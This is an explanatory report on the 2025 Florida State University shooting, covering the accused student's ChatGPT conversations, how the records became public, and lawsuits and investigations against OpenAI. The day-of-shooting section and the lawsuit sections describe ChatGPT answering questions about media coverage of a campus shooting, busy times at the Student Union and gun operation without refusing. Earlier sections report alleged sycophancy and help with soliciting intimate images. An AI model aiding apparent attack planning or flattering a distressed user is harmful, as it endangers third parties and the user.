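# Phoenix Ikner's ChatGPT conversations before the 2025 Florida State University shooting

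## What happened at Florida State University, and who is accused?

On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba and wounded several other people at Florida State University (FSU) in Tallahassee. Prosecutors accuse Phoenix Ikner, then a 20-year-old student there, of the shooting. He has pleaded not guilty, and no jury has yet tried the case. About a year after the shooting, Florida officials, news outlets and lawyers for the victims made public what Ikner had written to OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, in the year or so before the attack. Those conversations now figure in the murder case, a criminal investigation of OpenAI, and several lawsuits that survivors and bereaved families have brought against the company.

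### The shooting

Neither of the people killed was a student. Morales, 57, was a campus dining coordinator at FSU, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026). Chabba, 45, of Greenville, South Carolina, was a regional vice-president of Aramark Collegiate Hospitality, a food-service company whose customers included FSU. He was on campus for work that day. He was survived by his wife of eighteen years, Vandana Joshi, and by a ten-year-old son and a four-year-old daughter, according to the *Complaint* (2026) in Joshi's lawsuit against OpenAI.

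The attack took place on a Thursday in and around the Student Union, a building with restaurants and shops. According to the Tallahassee Police Department's *Tallahassee Police Provide Timeline Following FSU Active Shooter Incident* (2025), Ikner arrived at a campus parking garage at about 11 a.m., spent most of an hour getting in and out of his vehicle, and left at 11:51. Police say the first shot came between 11:56 and 11:57 and the attack ended at noon.

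A grand jury, a panel of citizens who decide whether there is enough evidence to bring a charge, later set out a timeline of the attack, reported in FOX 35 Orlando's *FSU police officer shot school shooting suspect while 'straddling' his motorcycle*. The jurors found that Ikner parked beside the Union at 11:57 and pointed a shotgun at a student, but the gun malfunctioned. He put it back in the vehicle, took a handgun and began firing at 11:57:24. He shot people on the lawn and near the bookstore. He killed Chabba outside the west entrance at 11:58 and Morales in the food court about a minute later. Cody Poppell, an FSU police officer, rode his motorcycle towards the gunfire and shot Ikner once in the face at 12:00:27, about three minutes after the first shot. The jurors judged that Poppell had acted lawfully and that more people would have died without him.

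Joshi's lawyers say Ikner left the garage at about 11:57, six minutes later than the police say he did. The exact sequence could matter because her lawyers allege that he was still using ChatGPT during those minutes.

Nobody has established a motive. Police found no connection between Ikner and any of the victims. The grand jury called the victims "totally random" and concluded that Ikner had acted alone.

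### Why the numbers of wounded differ

Some reports of the shooting say five people were wounded and others say six, while the indictment has seven counts of attempted murder. Two police accounts explain most of these differences.

In the City of Tallahassee's *Probable Cause Template*, the statement of facts police used to justify the charges, officers listed five people with gunshot wounds, identified by their initials, and two victims who were not hurt, J.W. and S.O. Ikner allegedly pointed the shotgun at J.W. and allegedly fired at S.O. as she ran from the food court. Attempted murder does not require an injury, so the seven victims account for seven counts.

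The indictment names none of the seven, as Caputo (2025) noted in *Hero Cop, Jammed Gun Saved Lives During FSU Shooting, Indictment Reveals*. The grand jury recorded that five people were taken to hospital, and Caputo presumed that the other two had escaped serious injury.

The sixth injured person appears in the other police account, which officers gave CBS News the day after the attack for *FSU mass shooting kills 2 people, injures 6; suspect in custody*. They said that gunfire had wounded five people and that a sixth had been hurt while fleeing. A count of six therefore seems to include this last person, while a count of five covers only those who were shot. The police department's early figure of eight injured matches the count of six if it includes the two people killed.

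No source identifies the sixth person or explains whether that person is among the seven in the indictment. S.O. was also fleeing, but the police statement lists her as uninjured. Either the sixth person is someone else, whose injury prosecutors did not charge separately, or the two police accounts conflict.

The day after the attack, CBS News reported that doctors expected all the injured to recover fully. But lawyers for Madison Askins, one of the people Ikner is accused of shooting, allege in her *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) against OpenAI that at least one of her injuries is permanent.

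### The accused and the charges

Ikner was a third-year political science student who had finished a two-year degree at Tallahassee State College the previous autumn, a university spokeswoman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). He had spent one semester at FSU.

Ikner's stepmother was a deputy of the Leon County Sheriff's Office, which polices the county around Tallahassee, and worked as an officer in a middle school. Ikner had long belonged to the sheriff's youth advisory council, which was meant to connect young people with the police. Sheriff Walter McNeil told reporters that Ikner had taken part in several of the office's training programmes. Investigators say the handgun was his stepmother's former service weapon. She had bought it from her department when it issued new equipment, and the grand jury found that Ikner took it from his father's bedside. The jurors also traced the shotgun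 to his parents' home.

The grand jury looked for warnings and found no threats or history of mental-health problems in Ikner's records at the Leon County schools, Tallahassee State College or FSU, according to WTXL's *Grand jury indicts FSU shooting suspect on murder, attempted murder charges* (2025). Caputo adds that some people had found his speech "rude or awkward", though not threatening. The finding covers only what the schools and colleges knew about him, which would not ordinarily include private exchanges with a chatbot.

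After several weeks in hospital, Ikner made his first court appearance by video link on 13 May 2025. WFSU (2025) reported that a judge ordered him held without bond and barred him from contacting the victims and their families. The grand jury indicted him the next day on two counts of first-degree murder and seven of attempted first-degree murder with a firearm. An indictment means the jurors thought the evidence was strong enough for a trial, not that they found him guilty.

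Ikner pleaded not guilty to all nine counts, and prosecutors intend to seek the death penalty, according to *Trial date for suspect in Florida State mass shooting has been postponed* (Payne, 2025). He changed lawyers after his public defender withdrew over a conflict of interest, and the court has postponed the trial more than once. He is in jail in neighbouring Wakulla County because his stepmother worked for the office that runs the Leon County jail.

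### Two prosecutors' offices

Two groups of Florida prosecutors have read Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT. They work for different officials and are pursuing different parties, but news reports sometimes confuse the two groups.

Jack Campbell is the State Attorney, the elected prosecutor whose office handles serious crime in Leon County. His office is prosecuting Ikner for murder. It presented the evidence to the grand jury, and Campbell himself asked the judge to deny bond. When the judge first set a trial date, Campbell said he was ready but accepted that the defence might need longer. "I know my evidence," he told Sutherland in *A trial date is set for accused FSU gunman Phoenix Ikner*. His office also released the chat records, which contain more than 13,000 messages between Ikner's account and ChatGPT from March 2024 to the day of the shooting.

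Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI on 21 April 2026, after prosecutors in his Office of Statewide Prosecution had made a first review of the chats. The announcement explained that under Florida law, a person who aids, abets or counsels a crime is a principal and can be held as responsible as the person who commits it (Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026)). The office is investigating whether that rule can apply to a company whose software answered the questions.

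They began with subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents. They asked OpenAI for its policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm others or themselves, and for its rules on reporting possible crimes to the police, from March 2024 to April 2026. They also asked for charts of the company's managers on three dates, one of them the day of the shooting. At his press conference, Uthmeier said the aim was to find out "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what". He also conceded that he did not know whether OpenAI could be criminally liable, according to NPR's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*.

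The attorney general also filed a civil suit against OpenAI in June 2026, under Florida's law on unfair and deceptive trade practices. The suit goes well beyond the shooting and includes claims about how ChatGPT collects data from children. It can lead to damages or court orders, but not a criminal conviction. The Florida Attorney General's Office said at the time that the criminal investigation was still under way.

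### ChatGPT in spring 2025

OpenAI had released ChatGPT two and a half years earlier, in November 2022. People used it through a website or a phone app, either free or with a paid subscription. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce fluent replies to almost anything a person types. Unlike a search engine, which lists pages to read, it composes an answer, and the user can then ask follow-up questions. The same service could explain a homework problem, suggest an exercise routine or answer a question about the news.

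ChatGPT users could also upload photographs and files, for example to ask what an object in a picture was. A memory function, added in about 2024, saved details from one conversation and used them to shape replies in later ones. Users could switch it off, but Askins's lawyers allege that it was on by default in every new account.

How much of Ikner's history ChatGPT could draw on when it answered him depends partly on its memory function. Joshi's lawyers allege that a few days before the shooting, he told ChatGPT he was struggling with his mental health, and its reply referred to his having said that he had recently become a Christian. ChatGPT would have needed the memory function for this only if he had mentioned it in a separate conversation, rather than earlier in the same one. Even with memory on, ChatGPT keeps only selected details, so one recalled fact is weak evidence that it had a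 full picture of him.

OpenAI has run ChatGPT on a succession of models, and the lawsuits focus on one called GPT-4o. Reese Gourley, a student who was critically injured in the attack, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into one week to launch a day ahead of Google, according to WTXL's *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (2026). Askins's lawyers also focus on GPT-4o, and allege that the model Ikner used came out too early. Joshi's lawyers discuss both GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, a later model available as a preview since February 2025.

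Ikner allegedly used GPT-4o. The chat records begin in March 2024, but OpenAI didn't release that model until 13 May 2024, so an older model must have produced the earliest replies.

Askins's lawyers also stress sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users and flatter them. They cite a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew because it was "overly flattering or agreeable". OpenAI released it in late April 2025, about a week after the shooting, so it cannot have affected anything Ikner read beforehand. Earlier versions of the model may have had a milder form of the same fault.

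OpenAI denies wrongdoing. In October 2026 it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three of the lawsuits, arguing that a chatbot is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime and that ChatGPT is not legally a product, let alone a defective one (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

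## How did the chat records become public?

The State Attorney's Office, which is prosecuting Ikner, released copies of his ChatGPT conversations to reporters. The office disclosed in July 2025 that it might use some of them at his trial, and news outlets began publishing extracts in April 2026. OpenAI says it approached law enforcement about his account after the shooting, but it would not tell reporters when.

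### OpenAI's report to law enforcement

OpenAI sent a statement to several newsrooms in April 2026, including WCTV, a Tallahassee television station. WBBJ also ran WCTV's report, under the title *Alleged Florida State shooter used ChatGPT to plan attack, victim’s attorneys claim*. OpenAI said that "after learning of the incident in late April 2025" it had identified an account "believed to be associated with the suspect", shared this information with law enforcement and cooperated with the authorities.

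The shooting was national news by 18 April at the latest, so OpenAI is unlikely to have first heard of it in "late April". The phrase may instead refer to when its staff found the account. The version that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted on 21 April 2026 no longer gave the month and said only "after learning of the incident". The Florida Phoenix, a nonprofit news outlet, asked when OpenAI had contacted law enforcement and how its reporting system worked, but the spokesperson answered neither question, according to the Phoenix's report in Orlando Weekly.

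OpenAI did not name the agency it contacted or describe what it handed over in either version. "This information" could mean the account's whole history or only the fact that the account existed. Investigators may therefore have got the conversations another way, for example from Ikner's devices or by serving a warrant on the company.

State Attorney Jack Campbell came closest to explaining how investigators obtained the records, in an interview for WTXL's *ChatGPT records give insight into mind of alleged gunman*. Asked about privacy laws, he compared reading a suspect's AI conversations to reading a diary, which is also "very invasive," and said investigators use warrants, subpoenas and other methods that judges approve. He was describing such cases in general, and did not say which method his investigators had used for Ikner's account or whether they already knew of the account when OpenAI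 contacted them.

### The discovery filing

Prosecutors put the conversations on the court record on 31 July 2025, about eleven weeks after the grand jury indicted Ikner. The case was in discovery, the stage before trial when the prosecution and defence disclose their evidence to each other. WBBJ reported that prosecutors listed more than 270 ChatGPT conversations and images as exhibits in their answer to the defence.

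Listing an item means only that prosecutors may want to use it. They can drop it before trial, and the defence can ask the judge to keep it from the jury. NPR reported in April 2026 that AI messages had been "entered into evidence", but this was an overstatement because the trial had not begun.

The filing also had a consequence outside the courtroom. In Florida, the disclosure of evidence to a defendant usually opens it to everyone else.

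### Florida's public records law

Government records in Florida are public by default. Under chapter 119 of the state's statutes, state, county and municipal records "shall be open for personal inspection by any person" (Scenic Florida, *Chapter 119, Florida Statutes*), so someone requesting a record does not have to be a journalist or a party to a case.

The legislature has made many exceptions, including one for "active criminal investigative information", as the Syfert Injury Law Firm quotes it. The statutory text published by the Florida Senate defines this as information about an identifiable person or group that a criminal justice agency compiles while investigating a specific act. Ikner's conversations would have fitted that description once investigators collected them, so the State Attorney's Office could probably have refused to release them in the first weeks of the case.

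But the definition leaves out documents that an agency has given, or must by law give, to the person arrested. Once prosecutors have disclosed a document to the defence, they can therefore no longer withhold it as part of an active investigation, with two exceptions. According to the Florida Senate text, from an edition of about 2012, the identity of certain crime victims, including victims of sexual offences, stays protected, and the judge in a criminal case can order that certain items stay confidential.

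This is probably why Campbell's office released the chat records, although the news reports do not quote the office on its legal grounds. The timing fits, since the releases came after the disclosure to the defence. The office also released other trial evidence, including body-camera footage and recordings of emergency calls, according to Police1's *Florida State University campus shooting records show police response*, and WKMG (2026), an Orlando television station, obtained video from inside the Student Union.

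The same law probably explains why the public has seen much of what Ikner wrote but little of what happened inside OpenAI. The Office of Statewide Prosecution has subpoenaed the company's policies and staff lists, which would go into the file of a separate criminal investigation. The exemption should still apply to them while that investigation is active and nobody has been arrested in it.

### The first reports, April 2026

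The chats became news on 6 April 2026, when Ryan Hobbs and Dean LeBoeuf, lawyers for the family of Robert Morales, told WCTV that they planned to sue over ChatGPT's part in the shooting. They said Ikner had been in "constant communication" with the chatbot beforehand and that they had "reason to believe" it might have advised him.

Hobbs, who represents Morales's widow, Betty, was more guarded. In an email quoted in the Tallahassee Democrat's *Lawsuit planned against ChatGPT over alleged link to accused FSU gunman*, he wrote that "we have been advised" of the constant communication, which suggests somebody had told him about the messages and he had not yet studied them himself.

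WCTV then obtained the chat records from the State Attorney's Office and was the first to report what was in them. Its report was out by Thursday 9 April, when the Florida Phoenix credited WCTV with the first report in an article that WLRN also published as *Uthmeier launches investigation into ChatGPT for role in FSU school shooting* (2026). The public learned that Ikner's account was in use minutes before the first shot because WCTV's journalists also compared the times of the last messages with the police timeline of the attack.

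Other newsrooms requested the same records. Reporters for WKMG's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026), published on 9 April, made a public records request to the State Attorney's Office and received what they called "thousands of conversations". WTXL, a Tallahassee station, described "thousands of records" from the same office. At about this time, LeBoeuf said he hoped to sue in less than a month, according to the headline of WTXL's *WITHIN 30 DAYS, HOPEFULLY LESS*.

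Campbell would not discuss what his office had released. "I won't be commenting on the evidence at all until we're in the courtroom," he told WPTV. Prosecutors have good reason to be careful before a trial, since publicity can make it harder to find an impartial jury. But because he stayed silent, reporters, lawyers preparing to sue OpenAI, and the attorney general were the first to explain the messages to the public.

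### The attorney general's two announcements

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced an investigation of OpenAI in a post on X on 9 April. *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Fabbro, 2026) reported the post that morning. WPTV incorrectly dated the announcement to Wednesday, a day earlier. Uthmeier's concerns included the shooting, child safety and national security. His office would not say whether the investigation was civil or criminal, according to WLRN.

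WCTV's report was already out by then. Uthmeier said his office had "learned" that ChatGPT might have helped the gunman, but he did not say from whom or claim that his prosecutors had read the messages.

He made that claim only on 21 April, when he announced the criminal investigation. The Florida Attorney General's Office did not explain how the prosecutors had got their copy, though they could presumably have easily got one from Campbell's office. Mazzei reports in *Criminal inquiry into ChatGPT after claims chatbot advised university shooter suspect* (The New York Times) that the earlier investigation, now described as civil, would continue alongside the new one.

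### Who had read the messages?

On 16 April, between the two announcements, the Florida Phoenix published the most detailed account of the chat records. Its reporters had more than 13,000 messages. News4JAX's *1 year after FSU shooting, records reveal suspect’s ChatGPT messages* (2026) gave the same figure the next day, the anniversary of the shooting, citing records from the State Attorney's Office.

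The Phoenix has given two accounts of where it got its copy of the messages. In April it reported that the State Attorney's Office had provided them. In May, its article *Alleged FSU shooter was ‘co-conspiring’ with ChatGPT, new lawsuit alleges* (Waagmeester, 2026) said the Morales family had. Both accounts may be partly right, if the family's lawyers passed on a copy they had received from prosecutors.

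WCTV and WKMG got their copies of the chats from the State Attorney's Office, and The New York Times obtained messages through its own public records request, as Mazzei reported. The family's lawyers, who were preparing to sue and could have left things out, were therefore not the only source. Where the three outlets describe the same exchanges, such as Ikner's question about how the country would react to a shooting at FSU, their accounts agree.

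At least five newsrooms worked from the transcripts: WCTV, WKMG, WTXL, the Florida Phoenix and The New York Times. News4JAX appears to have had them too. Many other reports were second-hand. Hoodline's *FSU Student Union Shooting* (2026), written with AI assistance, drew on the lawyers' statement to WCTV, and Police1 took its description of the messages from the same station. Futurism relied on the Florida Phoenix. The Phoenix had relied on WCTV for its first article, a week before it published its own findings. The Associated Press report in Fortune (2026) drew on Uthmeier's announcement and OpenAI's reply for its account of the criminal investigation.

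Many articles therefore rely on a few readings of the transcripts, and errors appeared as the story spread. Police1 reported that relatives of a victim had already sued OpenAI, when their lawyers had only said that they would. It also repeated WCTV's claim that the conversations did not turn towards violence until days before the shooting. WKMG, which had the transcripts, found questions about terrorism going back to 2024. Whether those count as a turn towards violence is debatable, but Police1 did not mention them.

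Even the newsrooms that had the transcripts printed only extracts. Their reporters had to choose a few dozen exchanges from thousands, and they chose the most alarming.

### What the lawsuits added

Lawyers for Vandana Joshi, Tiru Chabba's widow, filed her suit against OpenAI and Ikner on Sunday 10 May and announced it outside the federal courthouse in Tallahassee the next day. According to Waagmeester, the Morales family, whose lawyers had spoken first, had not yet sued but still intended to.

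Joshi's lawyers say their account comes from "chat logs obtained by Florida law enforcement". The *Complaint* describes exchanges that the April reports from WCTV, WKMG and the Florida Phoenix did not mention, including photographs of guns that Ikner allegedly uploaded and conversations about attempts to assassinate Donald Trump. It also quotes some of ChatGPT's answers at length, whereas reporters had mostly quoted a sentence or two.

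These details are allegations by one side in a lawsuit. Her lawyers give no date for many of the conversations and no exhibit numbers for the answers they quote, so their account is hard to check against the chat records.

At least one of the long quotations is probably not exact. Joshi's lawyers and those of Madison Askins, who sued in July, both quote ChatGPT's answer to Ikner's question about how the country would react to a shooting at FSU. The two versions open with the same sentences and then differ. The version in Askins's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* includes a campus lockdown and condolences from the president, and the Florida Phoenix also found both in the answer. Neither appears in the version from Joshi's lawyers, which is shorter and reads like a summary. Joshi's lawyers probably condensed the reply and presented it as a quotation, although ChatGPT could have answered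 the same question twice. The difference hardly changes the meaning, but it is a reason to prefer the transcripts to the lawyers' quotations where both are available.

The agreement between the lawsuits does little to confirm their allegations about the chats. Askins's lawyers make many of the same allegations that Joshi's lawyers made two months earlier, often in nearly the same words and order.

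### How large is the record?

News reports give several figures for the size of the record, and they count different things.

The largest figure, more than 13,000, counts individual messages. The Florida Phoenix described them as messages "between" Ikner and ChatGPT, so the figure seems to include the chatbot's replies, and Ikner probably wrote about half. Over about thirteen months, that averages roughly thirty messages a day, or fifteen from him. This supports the Morales lawyers' phrase "constant communication" as a description of how often he used ChatGPT. The count doesn't show what the messages were about, but the Phoenix found that he asked almost daily about things like homework, clothes and weight loss.

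The figure of 270 is the number of exhibits, each of which is a conversation or an image. A conversation can contain dozens of messages. The Slop, a minor news site, attributes an exact count of 272 conversations to the Florida station WFLA. That is consistent with WCTV's "more than 270", although WCTV's count included images. NPR's "more than 200 AI messages" is almost certainly a looser version of the same number, using "messages" to mean conversations and images.

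It is less clear how the exhibits relate to the full record of 13,000 messages. The obvious reading is that prosecutors selected about 270 items from a much larger collection. Each exhibit could also be a whole conversation, with an average of about 48 messages, which is a believable length for a chatbot conversation. In that case, the exhibits could include most of what Ikner and ChatGPT wrote to each other.

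The other descriptions of the record's size differ. Joshi's lawyers write of "hundreds of chats", in which case the exhibits could cover much of the record. WKMG reported "thousands of conversations", which would make the exhibits a small selection, unless its reporters meant messages. The prosecutors' list could settle the question, but the news reports give only its length.

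## What did Ikner write to ChatGPT in the year before the shooting?

Between March 2024 and the night of 16 April 2025, Ikner used ChatGPT mostly for ordinary things such as homework, clothes, exercise and messages to girls he liked. He also wrote about loneliness and suicide throughout that time. He was asking about terrorism by mid-2024 and about earlier school shootings by March 2025. Nobody has published a count of the messages by subject, so "mostly" is based on descriptions by reporters who read them.

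### Everyday use

Ikner asked ChatGPT about schoolwork, haircuts and weight almost daily, and several times a month he uploaded pictures of himself or his clothes, according to the Florida Phoenix. He asked whether he was "fat" or "ugly" and what he should wear. When he became fixated on someone he called a "church girl", he vowed to look like a "church boy" and thought of dyeing his hair to resemble hers. He also had ChatGPT write messages for him to send to girls on Instagram and GroupMe, a group-chat app.

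Vandana Joshi's lawyers allege in *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) that the chatbot also planned his workouts and helped him decide to go to FSU. He had been there for only one semester, so the conversation about FSU probably took place in 2024.

Ikner also wrote regularly about video games. WKMG found that he asked several times for an analysis of Isaac Clarke, the hero of the science-fiction horror game *Dead Space*, and once asked how he compared with the character. Joshi's lawyers name only *Call of Duty*, a series of war games.

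Ikner asked about clothes and weight partly because he thought his looks explained his failures with women. He often asked whether it was "soft" for a man to be more "feminine", and he complained that society was against him because he was five feet five inches tall.

### Loneliness and rejection

Ikner told ChatGPT that women "hated" him because he was "ugly". He called himself an "incel", short for "involuntarily celibate", a label from online forums where some men blame women for their loneliness. The Phoenix found little hostility to women in his messages, although the label alone might suggest a motive because a few men who used it have committed mass killings. He was angrier with men, whom he considered "boring" and less capable of "empathy".

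He also asked why he could not relate to people his own age, according to WKMG. Joshi's lawyers allege that Ikner told the chatbot he had been bullied and described symptoms of depression.

Much of what Ikner wrote about rejection concerned one college student he had dated in March 2024, the month the chat records begin. He complained that she had blocked him on social media and sometimes worried that he might accidentally be "stalking" her. A few days before the shooting, he had ChatGPT take part in a sexual role-play about her.

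From September 2024 he also wrote about talking online to a 15-year-old girl in Italy. He asked whether this was legal, and ChatGPT told him it was not. On 10 March 2025 he asked how to get his "long-distance girlfriend" to send intimate pictures, and ChatGPT helped him. None of the nine charges against him concerns her. He may have exaggerated or invented some of what he told ChatGPT.

### Suicide

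The Phoenix dates Ikner's first suicidal statements to late March 2024, near the start of the chat record. On the night of 16 April 2025, he wrote that he believed God had given up on him.

He also asked how the police investigate suicides, how FSU handles them and how people in Tallahassee learn of them, according to WKMG. Joshi's lawyers allege that he asked several times whether a suicide would make the local news, and then whether an FSU student's suicide would.

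In *Askins v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), Madison Askins's lawyers treat those questions as a sign of Ikner's "interest in notoriety". They may be right, since on the morning of the attack he asked about media coverage of shootings. But a person thinking about suicide might also dread publicity, or worry about how their family would find out. Neither lawsuit dates the questions, which makes it harder to connect them with the attack.

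OpenAI has estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in any given week. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) calculated that this would be about 1.35 million people, given 900 million users. Mother Jones (2026) reports that suicidality is a core factor in many mass shootings, but almost none of these users will ever attack anyone. Ikner's suicidal messages were therefore a strong reason to worry about his own safety and, taken alone, weak evidence that he would hurt others.

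### Fascism and alternative history

Ikner described himself to ChatGPT as a Baptist who hated Israel and identified with fascists, according to the Phoenix. He repeatedly asked what would have happened if the Confederacy had won the American Civil War or Germany had won the Second World War. Joshi's lawyers say Ikner also discussed Hitler, Christian nationalism and how different political groups regard Jewish and black people.

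Some of this could have been coursework, because he was studying political science, but that doesn't explain why he said he identified with fascists. Asking what a German victory would have looked like doesn't necessarily mean wishing for one, since alternative history is a popular kind of fiction. The published extracts are too short to show whether the rest came from study, curiosity or belief.

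Joshi's lawyers also allege that Ikner asked about the attempts to assassinate Donald Trump, including what would have happened immediately afterwards if Trump had died, and wanted details about the would-be assassins. They give no date, but he probably asked after July 2024, when a gunman wounded Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania. They mention Charlie Kirk, the conservative activist, in the same sentence, but Ikner sent his last message five months before Kirk was assassinated in September 2025.

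### Timothy McVeigh

Timothy McVeigh bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, killing 168 people and wounding nearly 700. According to the FBI, he feared government overreach and was angry about deadly standoffs with federal agents, such as the one at Waco, Texas.

The Phoenix found that Ikner asked ChatGPT about McVeigh at least three times. Nearly a year before the shooting, he wrote, "What if Timothy McVeigh was right?" WKMG also found this conversation, in which he asked whether the bombing was justified, and reported that he asked about McVeigh again in August and October. The station did not give the year, but the chat records include only one August and one October, both in 2024. The last of these questions therefore came about six months before the shooting, although the Phoenix's count of "at least three" does not rule out later ones.

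So McVeigh was an occasional subject in the long record, not one Ikner took up as he prepared an attack. His question has the same form as the ones about the Confederacy and Germany, and he could have meant it as a provocation or a thought experiment. But he came back to the subject twice within months, and asking whether a mass murderer was right is more troubling than asking what he did. The question suggests that Ikner was at least willing to consider a justification for political killing, though none of the published extracts connects McVeigh with a plan of Ikner's own.

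### Terrorism and earlier school shootings

A couple of months after the first McVeigh conversation, Ikner asked, "What makes the American Revolution different from modern-day terrorism?" That could easily be an essay question. He also asked about the terrorist plots in *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare*.

Ikner's questions became more specific in March 2025. In what WKMG describes as "an apparent rabbit hole", he first asked what terrorism is and how it relates to mass shootings. He then asked about notable terrorists in America, followed by the shootings at Columbine High School in 1999 and Virginia Tech in 2007, including whether those attackers were considered terrorists. Joshi's lawyers say ChatGPT told him that the Columbine attackers were not terrorists "per se".

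The lawyers also date conversations about school shootings to "the month before" the attack, and they list two more shootings, at the Covenant School in Nashville and at FSU itself. In November 2014, a gunman shot three people at FSU's Strozier Library before the police killed him. If Ikner asked about that shooting in March, he was already thinking about an attack on his own campus weeks before the one he is accused of carrying out. But the lawyers write only that he and ChatGPT "discussed" it, so ChatGPT might have brought it up as an example. Askins's lawyers say it did so on 17 April, when Ikner asked about media coverage of a shooting at FSU.

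The March questions seem to conflict with WCTV's claim, repeated by Police1, that the chats turned towards violence only days before the shooting. WCTV's reporters may have meant violence that Ikner himself might commit. If so, they could be right, since none of the dated extracts from before April 2025 contains a threat or a plan.

### Transcripts and allegations

The Phoenix and WKMG both found Ikner's everyday use of ChatGPT, his loneliness, his talk of suicide and his questions about McVeigh in the transcripts, so these parts of the account are the best supported. Of the two outlets, only WKMG reports the March questions about Columbine and Virginia Tech, but the lawsuits agree with its report. The questions about Trump's would-be assassins and the March discussion of the 2014 FSU shooting come only from the lawsuits.

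Joshi's lawyers state almost everything about the earlier conversations as fact and say that it comes from the chat logs. But they claim "upon information and belief" that Ikner was on ChatGPT in the parking garage. In American lawsuits, that phrase marks a claim that lawyers think is true but cannot vouch for directly.

Both lawsuits state as fact that Ikner uploaded photographs of the guns and that ChatGPT identified them. They also describe conversations about ammunition, how to operate guns and how deadly gunshot wounds are. Joshi's lawyers present these conversations as fact too, but Askins's lawyers allege most of them "upon information and belief". Askins's lawyers may not have seen those exchanges, or may have drafted more carefully.

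The dates of the weapons conversations matter more than their wording because they could help show when Ikner began preparing. Joshi's lawyers say only that he uploaded the photographs "at different times". The Phoenix describes several gun questions within about two hours on 17 April. If he uploaded the photographs that same morning, the published record contains no sign of practical preparation before that day. If he uploaded them weeks earlier, he may have been preparing while he was also asking about Columbine.

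Both lawsuits also contain claims that no transcript could prove or disprove. Joshi's lawyers write that ChatGPT "bonded" with Ikner, gained his trust and emboldened him. The messages could show that the chatbot flattered him, but the lawyers are inferring how it affected him.

### The problem of selective quotation

Futurism called Ikner's conversations "about as disturbing as possible". In one sentence about the 13,000 messages, it listed the word "incel", his belief that God had abandoned him, the McVeigh questions and the planning of the attack. Each item has a basis in the Phoenix's reporting, but a reader could easily conclude that most of the messages were like this and that he wrote these things at about the same time. The first McVeigh question and the message about God are nearly a year apart.

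Some of the lawsuits also make the conversations seem more recent than many of them were. Askins's lawyers say that Ikner talked with ChatGPT about suicide, school shootings and political violence in the "days and hours leading up to" the attack, and Reese Gourley's later suit makes nearly the same claim, according to WTXL. Ikner may well have raised all these subjects in those days, but he had been writing about suicide for more than a year, and the dated questions about political violence are mostly from 2024.

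Reporters and lawyers also knew about the shooting when they read the messages, so they looked for guns, shootings and suicide, and there was a lot to find in 13,000 messages. A similar search through the chats of another lonely politics student who liked war games would probably find some of the same lines, but nobody has published such a comparison.

Dismissing the alarming messages because there were so many ordinary ones would be just as misleading. The share of messages about violence is a poor measure of danger, since a person can ask for what he needs in a few minutes and may keep doing homework while planning an attack. Attackers often give signs of their intent beforehand, for example on social media, which specialists in preventing such attacks call "leakage", according to Mother Jones. Those signs may amount to only a few messages.

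Ikner's ordinary messages can make an alarming one more serious. Before he asked about a shooting at FSU, he had told ChatGPT that he was lonely and suicidal, and Joshi's lawyers allege that his chats made it clear that he studied there. Without that context, the question could have come from a journalist, a worried parent or a novelist, so the lawyers' argument depends on reading the messages together. WPTV's *Florida AG opens OpenAI investigation after ChatGPT records surface in FSU shooting* quotes State Attorney Jack Campbell as saying that AI records in general often reveal what people "were doing, what they were thinking".

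In the dated extracts, Ikner asks about political violence in general in 2024, particular school shootings in March 2025, and his own university on the day of the attack. His interest seems to narrow towards the crime of which he is accused. But this pattern rests on a few dozen published exchanges, and a single earlier question about a school shooting among the thousands of unpublished messages would weaken it.

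## What did he ask on the day of the shooting, and what did ChatGPT answer?

On the morning of 17 April 2025, Ikner wrote to ChatGPT about suicide and asked how the country would react to a shooting at FSU. He also asked what gets a shooting into the news, when the Student Union was busiest, what happens to school shooters in court and prison, and how to operate two guns. ChatGPT answered the questions, and no source reports a refusal. It asked about his purpose once, in an exchange about ammunition.

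Reporters have published exact times for only two of the messages, 9:27 and 11:54, both in the Florida Phoenix's report in Orlando Weekly. Newsrooms that read the same transcripts put the other messages in different orders. The table lists the messages alongside the police timeline published by the City of Tallahassee and the grand jury's findings, as Caputo reported them.

| Time | Event | Source |
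|---|---|---|
| Morning, order uncertain | Ikner writes about self-worth and suicide | WBBJ |
| Probably before 9:27 | He asks how the country would react to a shooting at FSU | Orlando Weekly, WKMG |
| Probably just before 9:27 | He asks about the last school shooting | Orlando Weekly, WKMG |
| 9:27 | He asks how many victims it takes to get media coverage | Orlando Weekly |
| About a minute later | He asks the same about FSU | Orlando Weekly |
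| Morning, order uncertain | He asks about guns, the Student Union, courts and prisons | Orlando Weekly, WBBJ |
| 11:00 to 11:07 | He arrives at a campus parking garage | City of Tallahassee, Caputo |
| 11:51 | He leaves the garage | City of Tallahassee |
| 11:54 | He sends his last question, about the shotgun | Orlando Weekly |
| 11:57 | He parks beside the Union, and the shotgun fails to fire | Caputo |
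| 11:57:24 | The first shot | Caputo |
| 12:00:27 | A police officer shoots him | Caputo |

### Despair, then a question about FSU

WCTV's reporters found messages from that morning in which Ikner wrote about his self-worth, complained that he didn't feel respected and expressed suicidal thoughts (WBBJ also ran their article). WPTV also lists questions about suicide among his messages from the last hours before the shooting.

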